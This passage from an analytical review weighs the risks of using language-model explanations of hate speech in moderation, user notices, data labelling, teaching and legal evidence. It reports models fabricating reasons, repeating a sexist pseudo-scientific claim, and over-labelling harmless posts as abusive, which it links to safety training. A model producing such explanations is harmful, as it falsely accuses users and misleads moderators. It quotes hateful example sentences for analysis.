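Even the gain of 2.4 points is doubtful. If 64.1 percent is 7.2 points above the score of the group without explanations, that group scored 56.9 percent, slightly more than the readers of GPT-3.5's explanations. The paper may have scored the answers differently in the two places, but by the figures in the table, GPT-3.5's explanations did not help readers with subtly toxic posts.

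GPT-3.5's explanations had large effects on some posts, both good and bad, that the average doesn't show. Without an explanation, 60.3 percent of crowdworkers failed to flag a post with a stereotype about transgender people, and GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy on it by 20.5 points. GPT-3.5 wrongly explained that another toxic post was harmless, and accuracy on that post fell from 55.4 to 39.8 percent. These effects were hard to detect from the crowdworkers' own impressions. About 77 percent of those who read GPT-3.5's explanations said they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78 percent of those who read human-written ones.

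Explanations also raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15, even when they only named a group. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the delay to extra thought rather than reading. People who saw only the group were also more likely to find the task mentally demanding (56 percent, against 41 percent of those who saw full explanations). An insufficient explanation such as "targets women" may therefore take a moderator as much time as a full one and still leave them to work out why the post is sexist.

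The safest kind of free text for moderators is an explanation of a word, because a moderator can look up what a slur means but not whether a particular joke is hateful. *Explainability and Hate Speech* similarly suggests adding free text to marked words when a post is complex. The researchers expected this to improve accuracy but not speed.

The vocabularies in *Explain the Flag* are a good model for this use, because moderators can check each entry against the Wiktionary page it links to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the descriptions, and two legal professionals reviewed all the Greek entries and a tenth of the English and French ones. They found more than 90 percent satisfactory, and most of the others needed only small corrections. At that rate, though, a few hundred English entries could still contain a mistake. Mistakes are most likely in entries for reclaimed words, because Wiktionary doesn't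 always reflect recent changes in how communities use a word. Some descriptions treated friendly uses as insults until the researchers adapted them.

### Ranking posts for review

A platform can also use a model to decide which posts moderators see first. The downside depends heavily on how common hate speech is. This is easy to overlook because researchers usually test systems on samples with far more hate speech than a real platform has.

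In the English sample of *Explain the Flag*, half of the tweets were hateful by majority label. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system had a precision of 0.92 and found 89 percent of the hateful tweets (its recall). These figures imply a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless tweets that the system wrongly flags. If *s* is the share of hateful tweets in the sample,

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × s / (1 − s)

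For English this is 0.89 × 0.08 / 0.92 × 1, or about 7.7 percent.

Suppose that only 5 percent of the posts on a platform are hateful. Of 10,000 posts, 500 are hateful, and the system flags 445 of them. It also flags 7.7 percent of the 9,500 harmless posts, which is about 735. Only 445 of the 1,180 flagged posts, or 38 percent, are hateful. The other 62 percent are harmless, but the system would still give a well-written explanation of why each one is hateful.

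The same calculation for the other two languages, with the 5 percent again an assumption, gives:

| Language | Hateful share of the sample | Precision in the sample | False-alarm rate | Precision if 5% of posts are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50% | 0.92 | 7.7% | 38% |
| French | 54% | 0.96 | 4.5% | 52% |
| Greek | 38% | 0.75 | 18.8% | 20% |

These estimates are probably too pessimistic for an ordinary platform. The harmless tweets came from datasets of hate speech and offensive language, and the researchers chose them to cover many identity groups, so they were probably harder to classify than posts about everyday topics. If the system wrongly flagged only 1 percent of ordinary harmless posts, its precision would be 82 percent. More recent models may also do better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But to reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, a system would need a false-alarm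 rate of about 0.5 percent, one-fifteenth of the rate in the English sample. A platform can measure its own rate only by having people label a random sample of its posts.

Even a precision of 38 percent can be useful for ranking. At 18 seconds per post, moderators would need about 50 hours to read all 10,000 posts, but only six hours to read the 1,180 flagged ones, and they would still find 445 of the 500 hateful posts. A wrong flag takes up 18 seconds of a moderator's time, and the person who wrote the post never notices.

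That holds only if the moderators decide for themselves. One-sided explanations can sway readers, so a moderator who reads 1,180 arguments for "hateful", most of them wrong, could easily accept many of the wrong ones. Moderators would do better to judge the post first and open the explanation only if unsure. Zhang and colleagues also propose limiting explanations to hard posts, though their aim is to save time.

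Moderators won't see the 55 hateful posts that the system missed unless a user reports them. Regularly checking a random sample of unflagged posts would show roughly how many hateful posts the system misses and whether they mostly attack the same groups.

Platforms can raise the proportion of hateful posts among those that reach a large model by using a cheaper filter first. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) explain that running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive. Large models therefore typically handle unclear cases, such as sarcasm, that smaller models fail to interpret correctly. If 30 percent of the posts that reached the large model were hateful, the English precision would be 83 percent. In practice it would probably be lower, because the harmless posts that got through the filter would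 be the confusing ones.

### Notices to users whose posts were removed

The 735 wrong flags in the example are tolerable if a moderator reads them. If the platform removed the posts automatically and sent out the explanations, it would wrongly tell 735 people that they had written something hateful. Each of them would know what they meant and could check the explanation against the post, but they couldn't see how the system decided or reverse the decision themselves.

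In the European Union, platforms can't avoid the problem by giving no reason. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediary services. Under Article 17, in the text from the Council of the EU, companies that host users' content must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post, cut off payments, or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their own rules. The statement must include:

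- what the company has restricted and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts and circumstances on which it based the decision
- whether it used automated means to find the content or to decide
- the law or rule that it applied, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The statement must also be as precise as reasonably possible, so that the user can appeal effectively. There are a few exceptions, such as deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

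Article 17 does not prohibit statements written by a model, but each type of error could conflict with it. An insufficient explanation like "the post is disrespectful to women" is hardly specific. A fabricated one makes false claims. An unfaithful one may also be a problem, even if it is true of the post, because the company must give the facts it actually relied on. The simplest remedy is for a moderator to read the post, decide, and approve or rewrite the reason so that it gives the actual basis for the decision. Courts may interpret Article 17 differently.

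Other articles deal with errors after they happen. Under Article 20, users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Under Article 21, they can also take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Article 15 requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. For the system in the example, a figure measured on a sample where half the content is hateful would mislead users.

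The European Commission is actively enforcing the Digital Services Act, which has been in force since 17 February 2024, according to the online guide *Digital Services Act*. On 30 November, the Commission announced that it had made Meta's commitments on reporting and complaints legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, 2026). These commitments concern duties in the articles next to Article 17, not the statement of reasons that Article 17 requires. Users who appeal will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026). In a separate case about scam advertisements, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that fines can reach 6 percent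 of a company's worldwide turnover.

A mistaken removal can do harm even if the user can appeal it. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, so repeated mistakes could lead to an account being suspended. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"; Ströbele Romero, 2026) lists unjustified account suspensions among the problems that Meta's commitments leave unsolved.

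### Whether a correct reason tells the user what to change

Many people who get a notice will want to edit the post and publish it again. A notice can be entirely true and still not tell them enough to fix the post, as a November 2026 study of denied requests shows. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 models explain why seven systems of written rules had turned down requests, such as those for computer access, food assistance or student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had savings above the limit and owned a home, either of which disqualified it. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the savings were too high, but if the family reduced them and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

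The study calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Let each reason *R* be a set of facts that is enough for a refusal, and let *C* be the facts that the explanation cites and the person may change. Then

the explanation is recourse-valid if and only if C shares at least one fact with every R

A single correct reason is therefore enough only if it overlaps with all the others. In six of the seven rule systems, 95 to 100 percent of refusals with two or more reasons had no single reason that was enough on its own.

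A notice explaining why a post was removed could be true but incomplete. Suppose someone writes, "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women, and immigrants are parasites." If the notice mentions only the remark about women, a user who deletes that remark and reposts the rest will get another notice. If the post had been "immigrant women are parasites", it would attack people for both their sex and their origin, and deleting the one insult would solve both problems.

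The most capable models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse-valid explanations for 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several reasons, compared with 23 to 70 percent for small open models. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the most capable models averaged 84 percent. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped the weaker models most, raising their rates by 14 to 61 percentage points. Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference.

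Recourse validity is also a lenient standard, since it requires only that some change to the cited facts would lead to approval. Arunkumar V tested the advice as written, using 13 models that addressed the applicant directly. Following the advice led to approval in only 8 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model.

An ordinary quality check would miss most of these failures. Three model judges rated 84 to 89 percent of the explanations highly for correctness, but these ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying the explanations that would help. When asked whether acting on an explanation would work, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, almost always distinguished the explanations that would help from those that wouldn't (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Platforms could test their notices with the same question.

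The study didn't cover hate speech, so applying it to removal notices is an inference. The study's rule systems gave exact answers, while a moderation model may judge the same post differently the next time. Some posts, such as one whose whole point is that women are inferior, also can't be reworded to satisfy the rules without losing their message, so a notice that suggests a rewording is misleading. A full list of reasons could also help people evade the rules, for example by replacing a slur with a code word. Arunkumar V raises this concern about access to computer systems but thinks people refused benefits should learn every reason. That seems right for most removed posts too, because a user who has misunderstood the rule needs the information more than a determined evader does.

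Kath and colleagues describe models as assistants that draft explanations based on a platform's policy, which should make decisions more consistent and appeals more transparent. This use is reasonable if a person reads the post before the platform sends the explanation to the user. Skipping that check is reasonable only if the platform has measured a low false-alarm rate on its own posts and a quick appeal can restore everything the user lost.

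### Labelling data and training smaller models

When explanations of sexist and racist content are used to train another model, a person has to check them before training starts, because the model being trained can't detect wrong reasons. A researcher can easily fix an error at that stage by deleting the example. Once a platform has deployed the trained model, fixing the error means training it again, and the platform may already have used it to judge millions of posts.

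Training classifiers on labels chosen by a vote among several language models works well enough to be worth the effort. Kath and colleagues describe a study of media bias in which three models voted on labels for 48,330 examples. Classifiers trained on those labels performed about as well as ones trained on experts' labels, and better than the models that did the labelling. Media bias is a different task, but labelling hate speech also involves subjective judgement, and voting reduces the influence of any one model.

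A vote can't remove a bias that all the models share, though. According to research in the same survey, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to label too many posts abusive, probably because of their safety training, while Flan-T5 and another early model labeled too few. Each tendency persisted across datasets and prompts. Three models that over-label abuse would therefore mostly make the same mistakes, and a small model trained on their labels would learn to over-label it too.

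The survey also reports that models often cleaned up toxic expressions when explaining them, which left out the words a smaller model needed to learn from. A polite explanation that never names the stereotype is therefore defective as training data. The researchers who found this problem solved it by writing more careful prompts and comparing the results with human explanations.

How many examples should people check? To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e*, with 95 percent confidence, they need a random sample of about

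n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If about 10 percent of the explanations are wrong and a margin of 3 percentage points is acceptable, the sample needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or roughly 385, explanations, which take a few days at most to check. The error rate for a single group can be much higher than the overall rate, so posts in dialect, posts with reclaimed words and posts about smaller groups each need their own sample. People who saw no suggestions should label the data used to test the finished model, since suggestions can pull labels towards the model's answers.

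### Finding doubtful labels in datasets

Using explanations to find mistakes in an existing dataset carries the least risk. The reader is a researcher who has the post, the annotation guidelines and plenty of time, and who can restore the old label if the correction proves wrong. Hu and Lee proposed this use for *HateXScore*, where researchers can use high scores to find labels worth rechecking.

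Many dataset labels are worth rechecking. When 18 specialists relabelled tweets for *Explain the Flag*, their majority label matched the original for 66 percent of the English tweets, 57 percent of the French and 72 percent of the Greek. Many of the mismatches came from different definitions of hate speech, not carelessness. A model that applies its own definition will flag many such labels as errors, so the prompt should include the dataset's definition. The specialists also disagreed with each other on 29 percent of the English tweets, where at least one of the three who labelled the tweet answered yes and another no. For such tweets, it may be better to record the disagreement than to change the label.

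A less obvious risk is that the dataset's labels drift towards the model's. If researchers recheck only the posts on which the model and the dataset disagree, every label they change will count in the model's favour and the errors common to both will remain, so the model will look more accurate than it is. To prevent this, researchers can also recheck a random sample of posts on which the two agree. Reviewers should again judge each post before reading the model's explanation.

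### Teaching

None of the experiments tested explanations in a classroom or training course, so any judgement about teaching has to rest on studies of other readers. Participants in the survey by Di Bonaventura and colleagues valued explanations because understanding abusive language often depends on knowing slang and slurs, and students would probably benefit for the same reason. Most of the crowdworkers in *BiasX* felt that explanations had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes.

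But students don't yet know the subject, so they are poor at spotting a wrong explanation. GPT-3's claim that science supports blaming women's complaints on their periods could do real damage in a class that trusted it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues make cultural bias the first of their three warnings about responsible use, because an explanation that contains a stereotype can further harm the people the original post attacked.

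Teachers can largely avoid misleading students by choosing and checking the explanations beforehand. They can also use wrong explanations as teaching material. For example, a class could compare a sound explanation of the hiring remark with one that invents a quota, and work out which claims the post supports. A chatbot that students consult alone needs more caution, because there may be nobody to correct its mistakes.

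### Evidence in workplace or legal proceedings

An employer might use a model to search staff messages for sexism or racism, or a party to a lawsuit might submit a model's explanation of why a message was discriminatory. No experiment has tested these uses, but what is known about models' errors is a strong reason not to rely on their explanations.

Hateful messages are probably rarer at work than on social media, so a larger share of flags would be wrong. Suppose 0.5 percent of an office's messages are hateful and the system has the same recall and false-alarm rate as in the English sample. Of 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag about 45 and wrongly flag about 770. About one in 18 flagged messages would be hateful, and each of the others would come with an accusation against a named colleague. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong.

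The people who decide disciplinary or legal cases are also badly placed to notice when a model's explanation is wrong. A manager or judge may not know the slang, the history between two colleagues or the joke that a message refers to. The accused person knows this context, but their defence can look like an excuse next to a fluent, apparently neutral explanation. A later correction may not restore their job or reputation, whereas a platform can restore a deleted post in seconds.

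A model's explanation may also rely on a definition of hate speech that doesn't fit the decision being made. *Explain the Flag* uses the United Nations' definition, which includes stereotypes and insults, and notes that legal definitions are often limited to explicit incitement to violence. A message can therefore meet the UN definition without breaking any law. The model may also never have seen a company's rules, so its explanation may not show whether the message breaks them.

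The evidence in such a case is the message itself, the conversation around it and what witnesses say. A model's explanation is at most an argument about that evidence, and repeating it does not make the evidence stronger. It may be reasonable to use a model to suggest passages for an investigator to read, or to explain an unfamiliar slur if the investigator then confirms the meaning in an independent source or with someone from the community concerned. If the accused person challenges how the employer found the message, the explanation won't settle the dispute, because it may not reflect why the system flagged the message.

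### The uses compared

No study ranks these uses, so the levels of caution in the table are inferences from the evidence. The last column shows which safeguards researchers or the law already call for and which are also inferences.

| Use | Main risk | Safeguard | Caution | Where the safeguard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding doubtful labels | A persuasive reason replaces a correct label | Reviewers judge the post before they see the explanation; also recheck posts without a dispute | Low | Inferred |
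| Explaining slurs to moderators | Wrong or outdated meaning, especially of reclaimed words | Entries with a source and both meanings, checked by people | Low | Researchers: *Explain the Flag* |
| Ranking posts for review | Moderators accept wrong flags; nobody sees missed posts | A person decides every case; random checks of unflagged posts | Moderate | Inferred |
| Explaining to moderators why a post is hateful | A wrong reason changes a correct judgement | Explanations only for hard posts; moderators judge first | Moderate | Hard posts only: Zhang and colleagues. Judging first: inferred |
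| Labelling data, training smaller models | The new model learns the old one's errors | Human checks of random samples; separate test data labelled by people | Moderate | Human checks: Kath and colleagues. Test data: inferred |
| Teaching | Students learn a false claim or a stereotype | The teacher selects and checks the explanations | Moderate | Inferred |
| Notices to users | False accusations; advice that doesn't work | A person approves the reason; the notice names every violation; people supervise appeals | High | Every reason: Arunkumar V, for benefits. Appeals: EU law. Approval: inferred |
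| Workplace or legal evidence | Unjust punishment that nobody can fully undo | Decide from the original messages and their context; don't admit the explanation as evidence | Very high | Inferred |
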